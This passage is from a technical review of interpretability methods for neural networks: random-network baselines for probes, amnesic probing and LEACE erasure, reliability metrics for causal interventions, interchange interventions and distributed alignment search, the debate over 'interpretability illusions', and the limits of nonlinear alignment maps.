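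Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and for randomised versions of them. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained networks, particularly in the larger models. The method performed near chance on a control in which each occurrence of a token had a new random vector, so it does not give everything a high score.

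The features still differed in kind. In the random networks, each feature tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, at every depth. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. A feature that responds only to "Tuesday" is easy to describe, and a network needs no training to have one, because even random weights give the same token a consistent starting vector. The average score therefore did not reflect this difference, which Heap and colleagues found by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over tokens. They also point out that in earlier work on chess, sparse autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that useful concepts in chess need not be rare in the way many concepts in language are.

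### When an untrained network scores as well

If a random network gets the same score as a trained one, the score is not evidence of learning, but the trained network may still have learned something. A S and colleagues note that their trained network produces good molecules and the untrained one cannot, so training must have changed something that the probes did not detect. For some properties, such as molecular size, where R² was already 0.996, the probes had almost no room to show an improvement. That can't explain the result for drug-likeness, where there was plenty of room. The probed properties are all fixed functions of the molecule's structure, which the network receives as input. The network's task is to choose the next step in building a molecule, and no probe tested that.

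A good score from a random network does not show that the trained network lacks the information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point about the layers of BERT that failed its test for part of speech. Much of the information is already in the word embeddings and survives random layers, so it is more useful to measure how much the trained network adds.

An average over layers can hide what training adds. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) used probes to detect whether a language model had memorised a passage, which an untrained network cannot have done. Averaged over layers, the effect was 0.188 for a Pythia model with random weights and 0.323 for the trained one. But the random network's effect peaked in the first layer and had vanished by the sixth, while the trained network's effect peaked at 0.643 in the fourth layer and was still 0.241 in the sixth. The cause of the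 random network's early peak therefore cannot explain the effect in the trained network's later layers.

More specific claims are also harder for a random network to satisfy by accident. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features in individual dimensions of the activations, whereas a linear probe can combine all of them. Out of 175 features, it found none in two untrained models and 11 in a third. The choice of variable matters too. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) tested whether models encode who did what to whom. "The dog bit the child" and "the child bit the dog" contain the same words, so fixed word vectors can't identify the biter, and the layers above have to combine information from different positions. The paper calls such a variable emergent if the trained network does better than a random one, which is closer to what Li and colleagues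 mean by "learned".

A trained network may rely on a variable that could already be decoded before training. Before training, a transformer's attention layers typically average the vectors of the tokens they receive fairly evenly. In the two-machine example, a linear probe could therefore probably read the proportion of a's from a random network, and for strings of a fixed length this proportion determines d. Training might leave the early layers almost unchanged and change only the later ones, so that they turn d into a prediction. A comparison with random networks would then correctly show that the early layers had not learned to encode d, even though the trained network used it for every prediction.

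## Removing or swapping the variable: tests of use

A probe on the early layers cannot show whether the later layers use d. Suppose one layer of the two-machine network holds two numbers, the count difference d and the length of the string, and a probe can recover both perfectly. Once d is known, the length adds no information about the next letter, so the later layers may not depend on it after training. Changing the stored length would then have no effect on the prediction, whereas changing d from 2 to −1 would lower the probability of another "a" from 0.89 to 0.18.

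A test of use therefore needs an intervention, which Harding says should meet two requirements. It should reduce the information about the variable, in whatever form the later layers read it, and it should leave everything else in the activation unchanged. If the intervention also changed other information, a worse output would be weak evidence that the network uses the variable, since replacing an activation with noise ruins the prediction whatever the activation encodes.

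### Harding's conditions

Mutual information describes a whole pattern of activations, so Harding needs another measure for a single one and uses how certain a probe's answer is. Let g be a probe for the variable Z, and let g(h(s)) be the probabilities it gives for the activation h(s). The higher their entropy H, the less certain the probe. An intervention is a function a that turns one activation into another. It meets the ablation condition if

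H(g(a(h(s)))) > H(g(h(s)))

for every successful probe g that is a plausible stand-in for the later layers. For example, if a probe gives "singular" a probability of 0.95 before the intervention and 0.5 after it, the entropy rises from 0.29 bits to 1 bit. A change from 0.95 to 0.05 would not count, because the probe would be just as certain, though of the opposite answer.

The control condition covers every other variable Y. For every plausible successful probe g_Y,

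D_KL(g_Y(h(s)) ‖ g_Y(a(h(s)))) ≈ 0,

where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Harding illustrates the need for this with the sentence "The man with the children [MASK] at us", in which BERT correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". Suppose that after an intervention on the encoded number of the nouns, BERT finds the two verbs equally likely. It seems that BERT was using the nouns' number. But if the intervention also scrambled the encoded grammatical structure, BERT may simply have lost track of which noun was the subject.

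An ablation of Z is an intervention that meets both conditions. On Harding's definition, the network uses the information on input s if an ablation makes the output worse. If BERT rejects the waltz sentence because it encodes "waltzes" as a verb, removing that information might improve the output. BERT would then count as not using the information on that input, even though the information caused the mistake. Averaging the effect over the whole task avoids most of this problem.

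For misrepresentation, Harding replaces removal with correction. Let q be the true label, written as a probability distribution. A correction must satisfy

D_KL(q ‖ g(a(h(s)))) < D_KL(q ‖ g(h(s)))

for every plausible successful probe, and must also meet the control condition. The activation misrepresents Z if a correction improves the output. In the waltz example, q gives "noun" a probability of 1, so the divergence is −log₂ of the probe's probability for "noun". Raising that probability from 0.1 to 0.8 lowers the divergence from 3.3 bits to 0.3. If BERT's output stays the same after that, the mistake probably arose elsewhere.

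### Which probes are plausible

Both conditions refer to every plausible probe, but nobody knows how to list them all. No component in the later layers explicitly outputs "noun" or "verb", so researchers can't look up how those layers decode part of speech. Harding suggests some constraints. For example, if the later layers are linear, the probes should be linear too, and among equally successful probes, the simplest are the best candidates. Harding leaves the full specification as an open problem.

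If the list of probes is too short, an intervention can hide the variable from all of them and still leave it in a form the network can use, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use it. If the list includes probes powerful enough to reconstruct the prompt, the researcher can hide the variable from them only by destroying information about the prompt, which will usually violate the control condition.

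Harding proposes training several probes and treating them as a sample. Another option is to hide random parts of the activation while training a probe, so that it learns to find every copy of the variable. For the control condition, researchers have to choose a finite list of other variables, and they can compare how much each is disturbed with the effect of random changes of the same size. Some pairs of variables may be impossible to change separately, and Harding accepts that it may then be indeterminate which of the two the activation represents.

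### Removing grammar from BERT

The best-known removal experiment predates these definitions. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed linguistic properties from BERT's activations and measured how well it could still predict words. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, starts by training a linear probe for the property. It then deletes the part of every activation that lies along the directions the probe uses. For a single direction w of length 1, the deletion is

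h → h − (w · h)w.

For instance, if the probe adds the two numbers in an activation, the deletion turns (3, 1) into (1, −1), whose sum is zero. A new probe may still find the property along other directions, so the method repeats these steps until a new probe is at most one percentage point more accurate than always choosing the most common label.

Any large deletion could harm BERT, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. The table shows results for the last layer when BERT could see the word it had to predict. Its accuracy before any removal was 94%.

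| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Word accuracy, random directions removed (%) | Word accuracy, property removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech (45 labels) | 585 | 89.5 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (12 labels) | 264 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
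| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

The evidence that BERT uses a property is much better for parts of speech than for grammatical relations. Removing grammatical relations meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, which left almost nothing, and removing 738 random dimensions did nearly as much damage. When BERT had to predict hidden words instead, accuracy was 4.67% after either kind of removal, so that result doesn't show whether BERT used grammatical relations. Removing the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy by 32.2 points, while random removal lowered it by 4.5.

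In another control, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the network and retrained its output layer. With part-of-speech labels (12 categories), accuracy rose to 97.3%, slightly above the original because the extra labels and training help on their own. With grammatical relations it reached only 73.8%, a sign that the removal had also destroyed other information.

Removing the 12 parts of speech also caused the kind of mistakes we would expect from a network that had lost part-of-speech information, and general damage would not obviously cause them. On hidden words, BERT's accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, while random removal left it at 84%. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after it. In one sentence,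 it predicted "rotate" instead of "and".

Probe accuracy did not predict importance. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between the two was 0.085. Six properties are too few to estimate a correlation well, but the phrase boundaries are enough to show that a probe can accurately find an unimportant property. A linear probe found them with 83% to 85% accuracy, compared with about 59% for always choosing the more common label, and removing them did no harm.

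### Smaller erasures

Repeated projection removes far more directions than necessary. If the average activation is the same for every value of a variable, no linear probe can reach a lower expected cross-entropy than a probe that ignores the activation. Making the averages equal requires removing at most k − 1 directions for a variable with k values. So removing 11 directions would have been enough to eliminate the linearly usable information about the 12 parts of speech, and 40 for the 41 grammatical relations.

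Two later methods, mean projection and LEACE, exploit this. Mean projection deletes the differences between the averages. LEACE, from 2023, calculates the required change with a single formula and alters the activations as little as possible. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) recommends both for experiments like those of Elazar and colleagues, because repeated projection also makes random changes to the activations.

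Smaller erasures should cause less unintended damage, but they still remove only what a linear probe can read. In the earlier case, a and b are each +1 or −1, and the variable is whether they are equal. The average activation is already the same for both values of the variable, so LEACE would change nothing, and a later layer could still use the variable by multiplying a by b. Linear erasure also does not automatically meet Harding's control condition, because the deleted directions may overlap with those that encode other variables.

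*Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* adds the reverse test, which deletes everything except the dimensions that the probe selects. The study uses networks that classify whether one sentence follows from another, on examples where the features that determine the answer are known. Deleting the selected dimensions tests whether they are necessary, while keeping only those dimensions tests whether they are sufficient. If the network has the same information in several places, the selected dimensions can be sufficient without being necessary.

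### Completeness and selectivity

Researchers need to check whether an intervention did what they intended. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2025) measures completeness, which is how fully an intervention changes the encoding of its target, and intervention selectivity, which is how little it affects other variables. Intervention selectivity is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's probe selectivity.

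Both measures rely on validation probes, which are separate from any probe used to make the change and train on different data. Let P be a validation probe's prediction before the intervention and P̂ its prediction afterwards, with a subscript for the variable. P* is the intended result. The distance δ between two predictions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. For an intervention that replaces one value of Z with another, Canby and colleagues define

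completeness C = 1 − δ(P̂_Z, P*_Z),

selectivity S = 1 − δ(P̂_Y, P_Y) / m,

reliability R = 2CS / (C + S),

where m is the largest distance that any prediction could have from P_Y. For an intervention that removes Z, the intended result is an equal probability for each of its k values, and the formula for completeness multiplies the distance by k/(k − 1).

Suppose an intervention on "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door" tries to change the encoded number of the subject from singular to plural. If the validation probe for the subject then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. Suppose the probability that the other noun, "keys", is plural also falls from 0.95 to 0.76. The distance is 0.19 and m is 0.95, so selectivity is 0.8 and reliability is about 0.85. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low when either is low. An intervention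 that did nothing would be perfectly selective, but its completeness and reliability would both be zero if the probe was originally certain of "singular".

Every method that Canby and colleagues tested had a tradeoff between completeness and selectivity. Non-linear interventions were almost always more reliable than linear ones. A typical linear method moves the activation across the boundary between a linear probe's two answers. The non-linear methods train a small neural network as the probe, then adjust the activation to reduce the probe's loss on the desired answer as much as possible, within a limit on how much each number in the activation can change. Researchers have used a similar approach to edit the board encoded by a network that predicts Othello moves.

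The non-linear methods come from research on adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to an input make a classifier give the wrong output. An altered activation might likewise change a probe's output without changing the information the network uses. Independent validation probes reduce this risk but could share the same weakness. The more complete and reliable methods also had larger effects on the language models' behaviour, which is reassuring because behaviour doesn't depend on any probe.

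A later method makes the change without a probe. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) tested it on Llama 3 8B and Pythia 70M, using the same three measures. The method was more reliable than one linear and two non-linear methods on most of the grammatical tests.

### Swapping values in a sum

Removal can show that a network depends on some information, but it reveals little about how the network computes with it. Causal abstraction tests a more specific hypothesis. A researcher proposes an algorithm, matches its variables to parts of the network, and checks whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

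The Stanford AI Lab explains the idea with a network that adds three numbers. The proposed algorithm adds the first two numbers to get an intermediate sum, then adds the third. Given 1, 3, 5, it calculates 1 + 3 = 4 and then 4 + 5 = 9. Given 4, 5, 6, it calculates 4 + 5 = 9 and then 9 + 6 = 15. If the algorithm runs on 1, 3, 5 again, but with the intermediate sum replaced by the 9 from the second run, the output should be 9 + 5 = 14.

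Suppose the researcher thinks that a particular neuron holds the intermediate sum. An interchange intervention runs the network on 1, 3, 5 but gives that neuron the value it had on 4, 5, 6. An output of 14 (4 + 5 + 5) supports the hypothesis. The output will still be 9 if the neuron has no effect on it, and 15 if the neuron holds the final total. An output of 12 would be ambiguous, because the neuron could hold either the first number (4 + 3 + 5) or the sum of the last two (1 + 5 + 6). Other inputs would distinguish between these.

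Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. A network can add perfectly on ordinary inputs and still score badly, because it may add in a different way from the algorithm. The score also needs a baseline. Suppose a network answers every ordinary input correctly, and the algorithm predicts that half of the swaps will change the output. A neuron with no effect on the output will then score 50%.

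A perfect score does not prove that the swapped part of the network added the first two numbers, because the answer would also be 14 if that part held them separately. Harding also warns that copying an activation from a different input may change several variables at once. Researchers can choose two inputs that differ in only one respect, but this is difficult outside simple cases. They also have to assume that the network encoded the second input correctly.

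In the two-machine example, a swap can settle part of the dispute about what the network represents. Suppose we take the number that equals d from a run on "aa" and put it into a run on "b". If the later layers use this number, the probability that the next letter is "a" should rise from 0.18 to 0.89. This swap can't distinguish between a letter count, the log-odds and the probability of machine A, because any one of these determines the other two. But a swap between "a" and "aa" can rule out an algorithm whose variable has only two values, "machine A" and "machine B". That algorithm would assign both inputs to machine A, so the swap should change nothing. If the network uses d, putting the number from "aa" into a run on "a" should raise the probability from 0.82 to 0.89.

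### Variables spread across neurons

A network need not keep each variable in its own neuron. Let v be the intermediate sum and w the third number, and suppose two neurons hold v + 2w and 2v − w. For the inputs 1, 3, 5, the neurons hold 14 and 3, and for 4, 5, 6 they hold 21 and 12. The later layers compute the total as (3 × first neuron + second neuron)/5, which correctly gives 9 and 15.

Swapping the first neuron alone gives an output of 13.2, and swapping the second alone gives 10.8. Swapping both gives 15. None of these is 14, although the network follows the proposed algorithm exactly. The intermediate sum lies along the direction (1, 2), which combines the two neurons. Swapping only the part of the activation along that direction gives the neurons the values 19 and 13, so the output is (57 + 13)/5 = 14.

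Distributed alignment search looks for such directions automatically. It swaps the part of the activation that lies in a chosen subspace:

h_new = h_base + P(h_source − h_base),

where P is the projection onto that subspace. Training adjusts the subspace, but not the network, until the outputs after swaps match the algorithm's predictions as closely as possible. The researcher then measures interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs of inputs. Because the search aims for the very outputs that would confirm the hypothesis, a high score can mislead if the search is too flexible.

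### Controls for interventions

*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026) shows how much a result can depend on its controls. Liu and Chen trained networks to predict the motion of two colliding objects, then tried to change an object's velocity by editing the 192-dimensional activation. To find directions for the edit, they compared activations after an ordinary observation with activations after one in which the velocity was different. Four directions were enough, and they used a simple formula to calculate how far to move along each one, given the objects' current state and the requested change.

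They made each edit once and let the network predict the next 12 steps without further observations. To pass, the prediction had to match a simulation with the new velocity, and variables that the change shouldn't affect had to stay the same. Two of three newly trained networks passed. The third passed on trajectories with a collision, but on those without contact it met all the criteria in only 71% of cases.

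Liu and Chen compared these results with those from no edit, a random edit of the same size, an edit to the wrong object and an edit at the wrong time. None of these produced the intended result. The method also worked for most requests to change an object's horizontal and vertical velocity together, although Liu and Chen had fitted the formula only to changes in one of the two. This makes it less likely that the edits just triggered a few trajectories the network had learned.

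Edits to an object's position also appeared to work at first, because the predicted trajectories passed the basic test in all three networks used for this experiment. But they also passed after a random edit and after no edit at all. The shifts in position were small, so the original trajectory was probably close enough to the new one to pass. Editing the wrong object also failed to show that the effect was specific. Liu and Chen therefore don't count the position edits as successful, but they note that the network may still encode position and that a different edit might work.

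The velocity result also has a limit. After one time step, only about 2% to 3% of the strength of an edit's effect remained within the four directions, and the rest had spread through the other dimensions. The experiment found a place where a small edit changes the velocity that the network goes on to predict, but not a self-contained set of four numbers from which the network keeps computing the motion.

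### When removal changes nothing

A network may have more than one route to the same output. Suppose the two-machine network stores d twice, and the later layers read the second copy only if the first is missing. Removing the first copy would not change the prediction, even though the network normally uses it. Removing both copies would reveal the dependence on d, and so would swapping a different value into the first copy, because the later layers would still read it. But if there were three copies and the later layers used the value that most of them held, changing one copy would not affect the prediction.

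Elazar and colleagues found something similar in BERT. They removed information about the 12 parts of speech from individual layers and trained new probes on the layers after each removal. When the input words were unmasked, removal from any of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' accuracy by only 6 to 13 points, while removal from deeper layers lowered it by 17 to 46 points. After an early removal, the later layers probably rebuilt much of the part-of-speech information from traces that the linear method had left behind.

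Removing phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer did no harm, but BERT may already have finished using them by then, as Elazar and colleagues suggest. When BERT had to predict hidden words, removing phrase boundaries from some of the middle layers did lower its accuracy, although the loss for phrase starts was small. The evidence therefore suggests that BERT's output layer does not need phrase boundaries, but it does not show that BERT never uses them.

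Harding suggests looking for an effect before later layers can compensate, using the logit lens to get a provisional prediction from each layer. If the prediction gets worse immediately after the removal and then recovers, the next layer was using the information and later layers compensated for its loss. If no layer's prediction changes, it is more plausible that the network doesn't use the variable, but the removal may still have missed a non-linear encoding or a copy of the variable at another position in the text.

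## Interventions that produce the effect they were meant to find

Interventions can also produce false positives. A swap can change the output exactly as a proposed algorithm predicts, even though the network normally computes its output in some other way. The risk is greatest when a search method, such as distributed alignment search, has chosen what to swap.

### A pathway that is normally silent

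*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the problem with a network small enough to check by hand. The network multiplies a number x by the weights (1, 0, 1) to get the values of three hidden units, then sums those values with the weights (0, 2, 1). The hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and the output is 0 × x + 2 × 0 + 1 × x = x. Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit also holds the input, but its output weight is 0. Changing the second unit would change the output, but its value is 0 for every input.

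Suppose we run the network on 1 and swap in values from a run on 5. The hidden units hold (1, 0, 1) in the first run and (5, 0, 5) in the second. Swapping the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected.

Suppose we swap only the part of the activation along the direction (1, 1, 0), which combines the first two units. The two runs differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along (1, 1, 0) is (2, 2, 0). The new activation is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

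The two swaps give the same output for any pair of inputs, so both would have perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Yet the second swap leaves the third unit at 1. It works because the first unit's value differs between the inputs, and the swap adds half of that difference to the second unit, which affects the output. Makelov and colleagues call the first unit's direction causally disconnected and the second unit's direction dormant.

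They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. Given "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model correctly predicts "Mary". Earlier research had traced this ability to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Some heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use this to pick out the other name. The layer 8 MLP, a block of 3,072 neurons that processes each token separately, sits between these two groups of heads and seemed to contribute little to the task.

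Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction in the MLP's activations along which swapping values would make the model behave as if the names were in the opposite order. They did the same in the residual stream, the running total of all the layers' outputs so far, which later layers take as input. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% would mean no preference remained.

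| What they swapped | MLP (%) | Residual stream (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8 | 123.6 |
| Learned direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| Disconnected part alone | 0 | 13.9 |

Swapping the MLP activation only along the learned direction removed almost half of the preference, while swapping the entire activation slightly strengthened it. The MLP's output weights map at least 2,304 of its 3,072 dimensions to zero, so the part of a direction that lies in those dimensions can't affect the output by itself. When that part was removed (third row), the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%, as we would expect if the disconnected part supplied the difference between the inputs and a nearly dormant part affected the output. For the direction in the residual stream, removing the part that doesn't affect the name-picking heads made little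 difference.

Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so such directions don't depend on anything the MLP has learned.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations normally vary in some directions that later weights ignore, so a good representation can fail the diagnostic. Their example is the third unit of the small network, which fails even though it is the only unit that really carries the input. The part of its direction (0, 0, 1) that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, or 20% of the full change from 1 to 5.

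The same procedure keeps 40% of the effect of the misleading direction (1, 1, 0), so the misleading direction does better than the real carrier. This result depends on not rescaling the vectors. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales vectors shorter than length one, such as (0, 0.4, 0.2), to length one before swapping, and both directions then keep 100% of their effect. Either way, the diagnostic can't identify the misleading direction here, because this network's output depends on only one direction, (0, 2, 1). Removing the disconnected part of any direction leaves a multiple of (0, 2, 1). GPT-2's MLP has 768 outputs, so the diagnostic can be more informative there.

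Wu and colleagues also point out that the small network could be computing x − x + x. On this description, the first two units contain two signals that cancel. Swapping along (1, 1, 0) raises the output by 4, and swapping along (1, −1, 0) lowers it by 4. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction between real and misleading directions is artificial in this network, because rotating the coordinates of the hidden layer exchanges the roles of the two. But they consider cancellation an unlikely explanation for GPT-2. They argue that nearly every MLP between two communicating components should contain such a direction, and that it would be surprising if all those MLPs were involved in the task but their contributions cancelled out.

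The two groups also disagree about the size of the GPT-2 effect. The learned MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. They note that the measure in the table would show a reduction of about 50% if a swap lowered the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2 preferred the correct name much more strongly than that, with average odds of about 33 to 1. Reducing the logarithm of those odds by 46.7% leaves odds of roughly 6 to 1, a real shift that is usually too small to change the answer.

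Wu and colleagues object more convincingly to a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues found directions that made a larger GPT-2 model output Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so the result may show little more than that a search can force one particular answer.

If someone did establish a case like the one in GPT-2, Wu and colleagues would consider it interesting evidence about the network's causal structure. That is reasonable if the goal is to learn what the network could be made to do. But a test of use is meant to show what the later layers use in normal runs, and copying the entire MLP activation from a normal run did not move GPT-2 towards the other name.

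### When a part does more than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, make this comparison the standard for all learned interventions. Their baseline is whole-state patching, which copies the entire activation at some site from one run into another without any training. In the three-unit network, copying the whole activation from the run on 5 into the run on 1 raises the output by 4. Swapping along the perpendicular directions (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) one at a time changes the output by +4, −4 and +4, which also add up to 4.

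Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the effects of perpendicular parts add up in this way in any network, to first order, meaning as long as the output responds roughly linearly to changes of this size. Let Δ be the difference between the two activations, and let w be the gradient, which gives the output's sensitivity to each number in the activation. Then

effect of the whole activation = w · Δ,

effect of the part along a direction d of length one = (w · d)(d · Δ).

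The second expression, summed over a complete set of perpendicular directions, equals the first. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the combined effect of the other directions has the opposite sign.

Swapping along one direction can have a larger effect than swapping the whole activation, even if that direction doesn't isolate the variable from something that interferes with it. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's two-dimensional example, the inputs change only the first coordinate, so Δ = (1, 0), but the output is equally sensitive to both, so w = (1, 1). Swapping the whole activation has an effect of 1, and so does swapping along (1, 0), the direction in which the activations differ. Swapping along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, because it also moves the activation by 0.354 along the second coordinate, which the inputs never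 change. Swapping along the perpendicular direction moves the activation back by the same amount and has an effect of −0.207.

If θ is the angle between w and Δ, the best single direction has ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of the whole activation. This factor is 1.207 at 45° and grows quickly with the angle. For tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of about 80° in the last activation before the output. At that angle, a single direction can have more than three times the effect of the whole activation.

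Published results contain effects of this size. CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks, compares methods for locating variables. Distributed alignment search scores a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times as high as whole-state patching on it, depending on model size. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the benchmark's code had mixed up token positions, which affected 19 of the tasks. After they corrected this and retrained the directions, distributed alignment search still scored higher than whole-state patching on all 19.

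The other published case is less certain. In a 2024 study of sentiment by Tigges and colleagues, a learned direction scored 109.8% at a layer where swapping the whole state scores exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment and got 114.7%, with an uncertainty range of 85.0% to 137.4%, so the direction may not outscore the whole state.

They suspected that the training objective caused the excess. Distributed alignment search usually minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the intended answer becomes more probable, so it favours directions with large effects. They tested this in the last activation before the output, where whole-state patching has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. They trained directions from the same starting points and changed only the objective. With cross-entropy, the median effect in each of fourteen models was between 1.64 and 3.00 times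 that of whole-state patching. With a squared error that penalised any difference from the whole-state effect, the median difference was 3%.

Earlier in the network, directions trained with cross-entropy also had significantly larger effects than whole-state patching, at 16,489 of 18,221 sites across six small models. Training with squared error, using each site's own whole-state effect as the target, removed most of the excess.

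This is good evidence that the objective produces the excess, but it doesn't show that the squared error finds the right direction, since we would expect training toward a target value to get close to it. In the three-unit network, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as whole-state patching. In GPT-2's residual stream, the learned direction has a larger effect than patching the whole activation, yet it passed Makelov and colleagues' other tests. So we can't determine whether a direction is right just by checking whether its effect exceeds that of patching the whole state.

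At 4,300 of the sites, the learned directions changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, alone or in combination with another part of the same layer. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend against treating such an effect as evidence that the network uses the site. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the input.

Whole-state patching copies every variable at a site, so it can't show which of them matters. Its result also depends on the rest of the network, which still has its values from the original run. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan and Arbour, 2026) shows that the measured effect of a component includes its interactions with other components. On the name task in GPT-2, components whose importance depended on others appeared either irrelevant or more important than they were. A whole-state effect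 of zero therefore doesn't prove that the network never uses a site.

### States the network never produces

The activation (3, 2, 1) could never occur in a normal run of the three-unit network, because the second unit is always zero. This suggests checking whether an intervention has produced an abnormal activation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that abnormal activations are hard to avoid. Suppose a network's normal activations fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside. Grant and colleagues found that three common methods, including a version of distributed alignment search, moved the activations of real language models away from their normal distribution.

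An abnormal activation does harm only if later layers respond to what is abnormal about it. Grant and colleagues demonstrated this harm by building a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B, where B contains two kinds of input. They added the average difference between the classes to the activations for B, and the network then classified both kinds as A. For one kind, it did so only because the intervention activated a hidden unit that is inactive for every normal input of either class. They also show that an intervention can look harmless in the contexts a researcher tests and still change the output in others.

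Some studies now check whether an intervention itself produced the effect it was meant to find. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) measured how far its interventions moved the activations of a Gemma 3 model and judged the shifts to be within normal variation. Similar shifts at the next token position had a very different effect on the model's stated confidence. That difference makes general disruption an unlikely explanation, but a hidden pathway could still respond at one position and not the other.

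In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether distance from normal activations can identify misleading interventions. They added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters and made sure the pathways were inactive on every test prompt. If an intervention succeeded with the pathways on but failed with them off, it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

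On a task in which the models chose between "he" and "she", the distance to the nearest normal activation performed worse than chance as a detector, with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46. Interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to normal activations than those that succeeded without one.

Liu and Chen got better results by looking at the later layers. Their detector keeps each neuron in those layers within the range it has in normal runs with the same output, then measures how much of the intervention's effect disappears. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathways drove individual neurons outside their normal range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A more elaborate version of the detector helped in only some of these cases.

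When Liu and Chen trained distributed alignment search on the pronoun task with the more detectable kind of planted pathway present, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on those pathways. Liu and Chen had made the pathways strong, so this result shows that a search will use such a pathway if there is one, but not how often real networks contain them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In an unmodified Qwen model, about 30% of the successes on subject–verb agreement relied on such neurons, but only when Liu and Chen kept the search from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal.

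These low rates are compatible with Tanyel and Ayvaz's finding of inflated effects at most sites in similar models. A swap along a single direction never moves an activation further than swapping the whole activation would, so it can have an inflated effect without pushing any neuron outside its range. Also, much of the excess came from changes in what the attention heads attended to, which Liu and Chen's detector does not directly restrict.

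### Maps that can align any algorithm

The misleading interventions discussed so far changed activations along straight lines. The definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear interventions, because it does not require an alignment map to be linear. A researcher could train a separate neural network as the map, provided it is invertible. The map turns an activation into new coordinates, the researcher swaps some of those coordinates, and the inverse map turns the result back into an activation.

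Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the test rules out nothing if the map can be any invertible function. For any network and any algorithm, some map gives perfect interchange intervention accuracy, as long as five assumptions hold:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
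3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in suitable layers, to match the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
5. The network solves the task, so without interventions its outputs match the algorithm's.

Nikolaou and colleagues proved the second assumption for the final-token activations of most current language models. It means that an activation identifies the input, so the map itself can compute the value of every variable in the algorithm. The third assumption means that, after a swap, the inverse map can output an activation that leads to whatever answer the algorithm predicts. For a network that adds three numbers, interventions using one map would confirm that it adds the first two numbers first, and interventions using another would confirm that it adds the last two first.

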